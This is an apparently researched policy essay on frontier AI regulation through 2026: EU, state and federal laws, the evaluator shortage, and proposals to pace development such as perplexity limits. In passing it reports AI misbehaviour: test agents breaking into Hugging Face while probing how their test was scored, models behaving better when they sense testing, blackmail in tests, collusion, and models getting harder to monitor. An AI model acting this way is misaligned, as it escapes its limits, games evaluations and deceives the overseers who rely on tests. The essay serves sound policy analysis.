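These were alignment tests, which are generally less reliable than capability tests, yet they settled the matter, probably in part because OpenAI had an easier question to answer. It could compare two models on the same test and see that the newer one was worse, whereas Anthropic had to judge whether its models made a catastrophe substantially more likely in the real world. Bad results are also easier to trust than good ones, because a model would probably behave better than usual if it picked up signs that it was being tested.

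The decision was also much cheaper than the pause Anthropic had once promised. OpenAI could go on selling its existing models while it worked on another, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The case is good evidence that current tests can stop one product, but weaker evidence that they could justify halting development for years. However, Jackson (2026) reported in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI had recently paused work on other models over similar concerns. Jackson approved of the decision to scrap Astra 6.1 but objected that a private company should not be the one to make it.

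## AI laws since 2024: what they require and what can be measured

Since 2024 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have adopted binding rules for frontier models, although most methods for making such models safe were immature. These rules mainly require companies to assess risks and report on them, and none sets a level of safety that a model must reach. Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026, but several pending bills would go much further.

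### Which models the laws cover

Lawmakers usually define a frontier model by the amount of computation that went into training it, one of the few properties of a model that is easy to measure. A common estimate is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's strictest duties would apply to this model because they begin at 10²⁵ operations, but California's would not, because they begin at 10²⁶.

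Computation is only a rough guide to danger, because better training methods let a small model match an older, larger one. Governor Gavin Newsom of California made this objection in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a much stricter bill than the one he later signed. The EU's rules partly meet the objection. Regulators there can also designate smaller models as risky, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine state, international and company frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS.

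### The European Union

The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard them against theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can order a model off the market.

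The Act requires evaluations to use methods "reflecting the state of the art", so the duty becomes stricter as methods improve but never requires a method that nobody has invented. When the US Congress limited exhaust emissions in 1970, by contrast, it set the required result and left the industry to find the means. A "state of the art" clause works fairly well for capability tests, since developers and government institutes already run similar ones. It is less useful for alignment tests, because a company could run the best available test on a model that detects signs of being tested, and so comply with the law while learning little about the model's alignment.

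A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out the details and gives companies that follow it an accepted way to show that they comply with the Act. Most leading developers signed, though Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter covers four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and large-scale manipulation. Each company must decide in advance how much risk it will accept and hold back any model that exceeds that limit, so the code still doesn't set a fixed safety standard.

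The code was evidently written with a shortage of evaluators in mind. Companies must normally have qualified outsiders test a model, but a company is exempt if it searches early and finds none. One example in the code of such a search is a public call open for 20 working days. The company must then account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, depend on detailed technical standards that European standards bodies were late in writing. In November 2025 the Commission therefore proposed postponing many of these duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

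### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it protects its models' weights. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Companies must also publish a report with each new frontier model. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million.

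Officials can check compliance with most of these requirements without knowing how dangerous a model is. They check whether the company published its framework, followed it and reported incidents on time. The weakness is that a company can assess a risk badly, describe the assessment accurately and still comply.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 also banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed that ban, which would have required somebody to judge how much risk was unreasonable.

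Legislators in both states considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped the idea. CSIS reports that the requirement was in an early version of the RAISE Act but met "fierce opposition" and was removed. California's legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Both states now require companies only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Massachusetts's pending bill, S. 2630, has the same provision, so the public would learn who had tested a model, but companies would not have to arrange outside testing.

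Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires outside evaluation. A CSIS analysis covering events through June 2026 described the bill as recently approved.

### Do the duties follow the technique?

| Law | Disclosure | Testing | Fixed safety standard | Power to block a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Safety framework and incident reports, mostly to regulators | State-of-the-art tests; outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions | None | Yes |
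| California SB 53 | Published framework and model reports; incident reports | Company chooses its own methods | None | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | Company chooses its own methods | None | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same | Outside assessment required | None | No |

The laws mostly impose the duties that are easiest to meet. All of them require disclosure, which needs almost no new techniques, and none sets a fixed safety standard, which would need many. This fits the weak claim about ready fixes.

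Two details fit the pattern less well. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. A company can already do this with a model that runs on its own computers, though not with copies that other people have downloaded. Yet CSIS found that none of the later bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York kept the requirement. Risk assessment is much less mature, but all nine frameworks in the comparison include it.

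Leading companies had also already accepted the duties that survived. Anthropic and others were publishing safety frameworks before any state required one. CSIS concludes that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones "that mirror industrial practice" became law. Industry consent therefore explains the pattern better than technical readiness does. But the two are hard to separate, because companies are more willing to accept what they can already do cheaply.

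The state laws are weak counterexamples to the strong claim because they require little that the largest companies were not already doing. The EU's law is a better counterexample because legislators required developers to reduce systemic risks, and gave regulators the power to remove a model, before Anthropic had published its first tests of the filters that now come closest to a ready fix. But the "state of the art" clause makes it much less demanding than the exhaust limits of 1970.

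### The federal government in 2026

President Trump's administration opposed AI regulation in 2025, including state laws. Its position shifted after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, spoke of a possible order that would let companies release such models only after "they've been proven safe", which no existing test could have proved. The order Trump signed in June only set up voluntary government reviews before release.

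The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, is responsible for most of the reviews. It already had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The administration showed that it could restrict a model without an agreed safety test. On June 12 it used export controls to block people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, a related Anthropic model.

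In September six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord with the White House, which had no deadlines until December 3. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company has now agreed to hire an outside auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. By the end of January each should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and each aims to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

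The companies are thus hiring auditors a month before the standards are due. Stan notes that the auditors have no stated deadline for finishing. The accord also does not specify which "critical areas" the controls must monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the news site Semafor.

Congress started with a milder proposal than its current ones. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined a voluntary federal testing programme with a three-year override of state laws on AI development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The law firm DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the override could cover all three state laws on frontier AI.

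The sponsors turned the core of this draft into the FRONTIER Act and introduced it on July 23. It required independent audits, incident reports and risk-management frameworks, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not a formal sponsor of the revised version. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a full draft of the SAFE AI Act, which has two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, followed in the first days of December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three.

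| Bill | Who tests the models | Safety standard | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal standard | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government must approve each advanced model before release | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Government writes standards that models must meet | Yes |

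None of the three would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to third parties, and would let CAISI limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities.

The SAFE AI Act deals with the lack of ready technical methods partly by leaving the standards to an agency and partly by delaying most measures for 18 months, but the commerce secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would start almost at once. If the time horizons that METR measures kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold over those 18 months. A test that CAISI designed at the start would probably be far too easy by the end.

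Not all companies want a law this strong. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today.

All of these remain proposals. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

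### What moved lawmakers

Lawmakers' interest rose after alarming events in 2026. The largest was in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR found that about 700 agents took part and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

| 2026 | Warning events | Rules and proposals | Safety technique |
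|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | | | Misuse filters now need only about 1% more computing |
| April–May | Claude Mythos Preview | | Training on ethical reasons reduces blackmail in tests |
| June | | Voluntary executive order; first House draft; Illinois SB 315 approved (by June) | |
| July | Break-in at Hugging Face | FRONTIER Act introduced | |
| August | | | AI researchers reduce ten known failures in small models |
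| September | | White House accord; Senate draft | |
| November–December | | SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts; deadline for auditors | UK institute reports that models are getting harder to monitor |

The sponsors' explanations point to the middle columns. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, objected to letting AI companies regulate themselves after their models had escaped from tests and hacked other firms (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Schiff wrote that developers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). Charlie Bullock, who supports a revised version of the first House draft, traces the change in the wider debate to the Mythos announcement (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026).

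Warnings from inside the industry also mattered. The proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track AI systems' ability to develop their successors. Rep. Whitesides's office presents the bill as a direct response to a July letter from more than 1,300 employees of AI companies. None of these sponsors credits better filters or alignment training, which is unsurprising because the news about safety techniques was mixed.

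The 2026 incidents explain the autumn turn towards stronger powers better than they explain the first laws. California and New York acted in 2025, before either incident. Roll Call described the June draft as "long-expected", so its sponsors had probably begun work before Mythos. The FRONTIER Act's text dates from July 22, too soon after the break-in for much of it to be a response.

Proposing a bill is also much easier than passing one. A change of leadership ended the long deadlock over acid rain. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, and that may affect the AI bills' chances more than any technical advance that winter.

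### Who will do the checking?

Most of these rules depend on evaluators. CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes them as a new class of professionals who audit AI systems for the companies that make them. Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of qualified evaluators.

A rough calculation suggests that the number of evaluators needed is not, alone, the main problem. Suppose six companies each release four frontier models a year, and a team of ten spends a month on each model. That is 240 months of work, or about 20 people working full-time for a year. Stationing evaluators permanently inside every company, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, would take several times as many people, but still few compared with the companies' own workforces.

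It is harder to find people who understand frontier models, can handle dangerous material and don't depend on the industry for income. They also need secure equipment, as the UK's AI Security Institute learned when it had to suspend its riskiest cyber tests.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, drew a similar conclusion about a proposed federal testing requirement. It argued that the requirement would bind companies only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity", because CAISI would have to keep pace with every frontier release. The proposal also relied on private assessors, who would need to be recruited and trained from scratch. The institute suggested that government testing might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers.

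Independence matters because the company usually pays a private auditor and controls what the auditor sees. General Motors had similar influence over the tests of leaded exhaust that it funded in the 1920s. Government testers are not paid by the company, but they also need its data, so it may still control what they see.

An audit can also mean either of two jobs. The auditor may check whether a company followed its published framework, which is close to what accountants and security auditors already do, or judge whether the model is safe enough. Both need trained people and access to records. Judging safety also needs tests that don't yet exist for the most serious alignment risks, and hiring more auditors will not produce those tests.

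There is still little evidence on how the laws work in practice. Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 has been in effect for nearly a year. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, calls the law a "critical first step". It recommends that California increase its supply of evaluators and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also notes that the state still has to settle basic matters, such as how detailed a company's framework must be.

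### Rules that depend on missing measurements

The most serious criticism of the new bills is that regulators would have to base decisions on measurements nobody can make. The July version of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) refers to "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Like California, it sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. Estimating the risk of such an event beforehand is much harder than applying those figures after a disaster.

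For a misuse risk, such as a terrorist attack with a biological weapon, a simple estimate would be:

yearly risk = serious attempts × share that get past the safeguards × extra chance of success with AI

Suppose the best guesses are 10 attempts a year, 5 percent and 1 percent. The risk is then 0.005 a year, or one catastrophe every 200 years on average. If each guess could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true risk could be anywhere from 1 in 5,400 to 1 in 7 a year. Attacks on a company's filters help to estimate the second number and laboratory trials help with the third, but no test of a model can measure how many attempts people will make.

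Defenders of disclosure laws accept that the evidence is poor and see this as a reason to collect more. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks locking in bad rules and acting late leaves society exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies reveal what they know, so that later laws can be based on better information. AEI is usually wary of regulation, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also considers compulsory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The history of leaded gasoline supports this argument, since the first limits helped produce the evidence for stricter ones. But disclosure helps only if companies collect the evidence and hand over the parts that matter.

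Another reply is to let courts judge companies after harm occurs. Senate negotiators wanted to impose a "duty of care" on AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A court would then ask whether the company had been reasonably careful, and nobody would have to calculate the risk in advance. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks companies would face consequences for neglecting their other duties only if they were liable, but it found that the proposal it reviewed stated liability only as a broad principle. Liability is also a poor remedy for the largest disasters, which could cost more than any company can pay.

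Supporters of independent verifiers argue that specialists can update their tests much faster than Congress can amend a law. This is a good answer to the problem of outdated tests, but it doesn't help where no specialist knows how to build a valid test.

The effect of bills that would let the government block a model depends largely on who has to prove what. An emergency order requires evidence that a model is dangerous, which current tests can sometimes provide, as OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra showed. The MONITOR Act's approval system would require a decision on every advanced model, including those with ambiguous test results. If regulators approved all the ambiguous cases, they would stop only obvious dangers, but if they refused them all, they could halt most frontier releases until evaluation improved. Technical methods can't determine which of these mistakes is worse, as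 the EPA and the D.C. Circuit found when they disagreed about car exhaust in 1973.

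## Should AI rules wait for better safety techniques?

If no test can show that an AI model is safe, a government could pay for better tests before passing rules that depend on them. It could also pass the rules now and expect companies to develop the tests, or slow AI development until safety research catches up.

### The argument for technique first

*Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) contains one of the most detailed arguments against such regulation. Steven Koonin is a physicist who has been BP's chief scientist and an under secretary in the US Energy Department. He accepts rules on how people use AI, for example in hiring or medicine, but objects to global limits on developing more capable models. He sees three obstacles to such limits.

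Verification is one obstacle to international limits on AI. Other countries can detect a nuclear test or a uranium enrichment plant, but Koonin argues that training an AI model leaves no comparable trace. From outside, a rented computer cluster training a model with 70 billion parameters looks like one forecasting the weather. Self-interest is another obstacle, because "nations comply when compliance is cheap and defect when it is not". He cites the climate agreements and expects compliance to be harder to secure for AI, since AI also brings military power. Finally, limits on AI would take away something that doctors, farmers and software developers want, whereas few people feel deprived when their country doesn't build nuclear weapons.

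Koonin overstates the verification problem for the most capable models. By the usual estimate (6 × parameters × tokens), training his 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, that would occupy about 2,000 chips for three months, and a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 32,000 for the same time. Koonin's claim that a bedroom can be a laboratory is true only of running or modifying a finished model. Training a frontier model takes a large building with a huge power supply, which is visible by satellite, although satellite images can't show what the chips inside are computing.

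His point about self-interest fits the Kyoto Protocol but fits the ozone treaty less well, because trade restrictions made it expensive to stay outside the ozone treaty and later research made it cheaper to comply. Governments can therefore change the cost of compliance, though this would be harder with a technology that their armed forces want.

Although a leading sceptic, Koonin would adopt some binding rules before the techniques are ready. He would require American developers to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to share them confidentially with a government body. He also wants public money for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because he thinks governing AI will not get easier "until the underlying science does".

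Another argument for waiting is that an early law may preserve a bad measurement. Several laws define a frontier model by the computation used to train it, but Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* notes that newer techniques, such as training models to reason, produce more ability from the same computation. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. If he counted operations as the law does, some of the world's most capable models fall outside the state's definition.

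This is a serious flaw in the threshold, but a law can allow for it. The EU's law, for example, lets regulators designate smaller models. A threshold that only legislators can change is much riskier.

### How much evidence is enough?

Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, objecting to rules that were not informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. The same year, Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and other academics published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which called for policy to rest on a scientific understanding of AI's risks and of how to reduce them. They still wanted governments to act, by supporting that research and increasing transparency.

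In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued that demanding strong evidence before regulating favours inaction, because AI companies control much of what researchers would need to study. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used calls for more research to delay regulation. Casper and his colleagues proposed starting with rules that produce evidence, and listed 15 objectives for them, including registering models, having outsiders assess risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

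After the veto, Newsom sought advice from a group led by Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* took a similar position in June 2025. The group accepted forecasts, simulations and experience with other technologies as evidence, as well as harm that had already happened. They noted that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. They recommended more transparency, outside assessment, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. California's SB 53 adopted most of these recommendations but dropped compulsory outside assessment.

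The two sides therefore largely agree about disclosure. They are further apart on strict limits, where the choice depends on a comparison like this one. Waiting a year is worthwhile if:

chance the rule is a mistake × chance a year's research reveals it × cost of the mistake > expected harm the rule would have prevented that year

In an invented example, a strict rule has a 50 percent chance of being a mistake that costs $10 billion. If it is a mistake, a year of research has a 20 percent chance of revealing that, so waiting a year saves $1 billion on average. But if the rule would have cut that year's risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe from 0.1 to 0.05 percent, waiting also costs $5 billion on average. If both catastrophe risks were ten times smaller, waiting would cost only $0.5 billion and would be the better choice.

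Nobody can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe to within a factor of ten, so more research is unlikely to settle this argument soon. Disclosure rules are easier to justify because a mistaken one does little harm, and they make research more likely to find something.

The pollution cases also support gathering evidence while a rule is in force, as West Germany did with acid rain and the United States did with leaded gasoline.

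### What rules would lead companies to invent

Supporters of early rules also expect them to produce better techniques, as the 1970 limits on car exhaust did. Compulsory audits are a popular proposal. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Dario Amodei called in June for mandatory testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed the same month, asks governments and industry to set standards for independent evaluators and ensure they have funding and access to models. A legal requirement would give evaluators the steady customers that voluntary testing does not.

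But a rule tends to improve whatever regulators measure. When American power stations had to remove 90 percent of their sulphur dioxide, many scrubbers removed exactly 90 percent. This mattered little for cars and power stations because regulators were measuring the pollution itself, whereas a test of an AI model's behaviour only samples what the model might do. If a law required a low rate of blackmail in a standard test, companies could achieve it by training on similar dilemmas, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model might still misbehave in unfamiliar situations.

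Rules should therefore do most to improve misuse filters, security and monitoring, because an expert can attack these safeguards and see whether they hold. Anthropic's own 2023 pledge led it to improve its filters. A rule could increase spending on alignment research, but regulators would have trouble recognising a solution.

### Slowing down

Slowing AI development would give researchers more time, and nobody would need to solve alignment first. It would still require measurement, because each company would want to know that its competitors had slowed down too.

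The industry employees' letter of July 28, *Pacing the Frontier*, was mostly about this need. It had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), including those of Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. The effort they proposed resembles the American seismology programme of 1959, which paid for better ways to detect nuclear tests while negotiators were still arguing about a ban.

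In September, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had begun to speed up AI research that summer, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian states.

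Amodei also said he had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023 because the models of the time could barely deceive anyone or act on their own. Studying their alignment, he argued, would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. He now thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This is a reasonable argument about alignment research, but a slowdown in 2023 would also have given companies time to protect their models from state hackers, and governments time to train evaluators and write laws.

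His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), rejects a complete pause and outlines a law that would, among other things, make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait.

Suppose a company takes 90 days to build each model and can't start on the next until the wait ends. With no wait, it would build about four models a year. A 14-day wait would reduce that to 3.5, and a 75-day wait to 2.2. The real effect would be smaller, because the company could begin the next model with help from its older ones. An outsider could check compliance only by seeing which models did which work, so the rule depends on evaluators inside the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI,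 how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) considers Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but not a big enough one. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and therefore an agreement with China. Amodei writes that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

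Acting alone may cost less than companies fear. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement of a delay, according to Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). This is weak evidence, since investors may have considered the delay trivial.

### A limit based on perplexity

In November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure that companies could use to set shared limits. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower number is better. Text reaches a model as a series of tokens, and the model gives each possible next token a probability. Then:

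loss = −average of ln(probability given to the token that came next)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one-half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki expects transformative new abilities when the loss, or "log-perplexity", reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test data from its own code. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central proposal, which is that developers would agree not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone could be a replacement for today's monitoring of written reasoning. On November 30, OpenAI's leaders endorsed such shared limits but did not say where the first limit should be, who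 would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. A drop of 0.1 would have taken four and a half years at the old rate but now takes less than eight months.

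Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but raised three objections. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. His main objection is that the measure covers only pretraining. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on tasks such as coding, and this can make it much more capable with almost no change in loss. He compared OpenAI's loss figures with Anthropic's version of a general capability index. Faisal gives the numbers:

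| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. The nuclear test talks had a similar problem in 1960, when American negotiators proposed a limit based on seismic magnitude, which does not reliably indicate the size of an explosion.

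Kaplan also thinks a company could easily make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero will have infinite perplexity if the test contains a Z, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

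His third objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports the company's evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

Comparing companies is a more manageable problem. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. If two models predict a word equally well, each with a total loss of 1.2, the one that splits it into 1.2 tokens on average has a loss of 1.0 per token, while the one that uses 1.5 tokens has a loss of 0.8. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove the difference.

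Larsen and colleagues also warn that researchers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit stopped companies from using them, so capabilities could jump when someone lifted or broke it. They still think the limit would help if an independent body enforced it, because companies could improve a weak standard later. Besides loss, Kaplan wants to track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures relate more directly to the danger but are harder to take, and Anthropic has already struggled to tell when it crossed its own threshold for AI research.

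### Where the comparison with past cases breaks down

In 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, made an early attempt at such comparisons by asking the researcher Jonah Sinick how well policymakers had handled similar problems. *How Well Will Policy-Makers Handle AGI?* sets out six points of comparison, such as whether a threat requires global coordination and whether policymakers have strong personal reasons to deal with it.

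MIRI concluded that climate change was a poor analogy because its expected damage was much smaller, especially to policymakers. It thought the 2008 financial crisis was similar enough to be a small reason for concern. These were initial findings from a few cases, and Sinick had looked only briefly at CFCs. The six points also don't cover whether a remedy existed, so the exercise provides little evidence on whether rules wait for one.

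AI most resembles the ozone case in having few producers. About five companies build the most capable American models, much as a few chemical companies made most CFCs, so regulators know whom to inspect. But unlike a CFC factory, a model can be downloaded once its developer releases the weights, and anyone with enough computers can then run it. A rule that binds only the leading companies may delay others by no more than the months by which those companies lead.

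AI also has no harmless substitute. A refrigerator worked just as well with a new refrigerant, whereas the abilities that make a frontier model dangerous are often the ones customers pay for. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help a defender or a thief. Narrower systems could replace general ones for some jobs, but companies would lose much of what they sell. This makes strict limits on AI more like limits on fossil fuels than a ban on CFC sprays.

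Some AI companies could still profit from rules, as DuPont and the large oil refiners did. A company that has already paid for filters and outside evaluators gains if its rivals must do the same. But DuPont had a more expensive product to sell once CFCs were gone, and no AI company has a comparable safe alternative. Amodei's position on liability is some evidence that he wants more than protection from competitors. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that obeying a federal law should not shield a company from lawsuits and that states should be free to go further in most areas. However, the bill Anthropic circulated in October was weaker than Congress's leading proposal at the time, so lawmakers have reason to judge the company by the bills it supports.

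The hardest difference to overcome between AI and the past cases is that nobody can easily confirm an alignment fix. Scientists could measure chlorine in the stratosphere and lead in children's blood, and see both fall. A company that slows down until its models are safe has no equally reliable way to tell when it can speed up again. This is a reason not to make every release depend on proof of alignment, but it doesn't weaken the case for rules on security, incident reports or access for evaluators.

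AI is also changing faster than any of the earlier technologies. The Clean Air Act gave carmakers about five years to cut emissions, and the ozone treaty came thirteen years after the first warning. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could barely program four years earlier and now write most of the code at leading AI companies. Safety techniques can improve quickly too, as misuse filters did. But legislation has not become faster, so a government that starts writing a rule only when a technique is ready may finish after the technique is out of date.

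A crisis can speed up legislation, as the 1924 deaths at Standard Oil's lead plant did in several states. In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener warns against relying on this for the rarest and largest disasters. People tend to demand action on risks they can easily remember, which excludes catastrophes that have never happened. If the first one is large enough, it may also destroy the institutions that would have learned from it. The Hugging Face break-in was a less damaging warning, and American lawmakers responded within months. But they could use only the proposals and evaluators they already had, and both take longer to prepare than public attention usually lasts.
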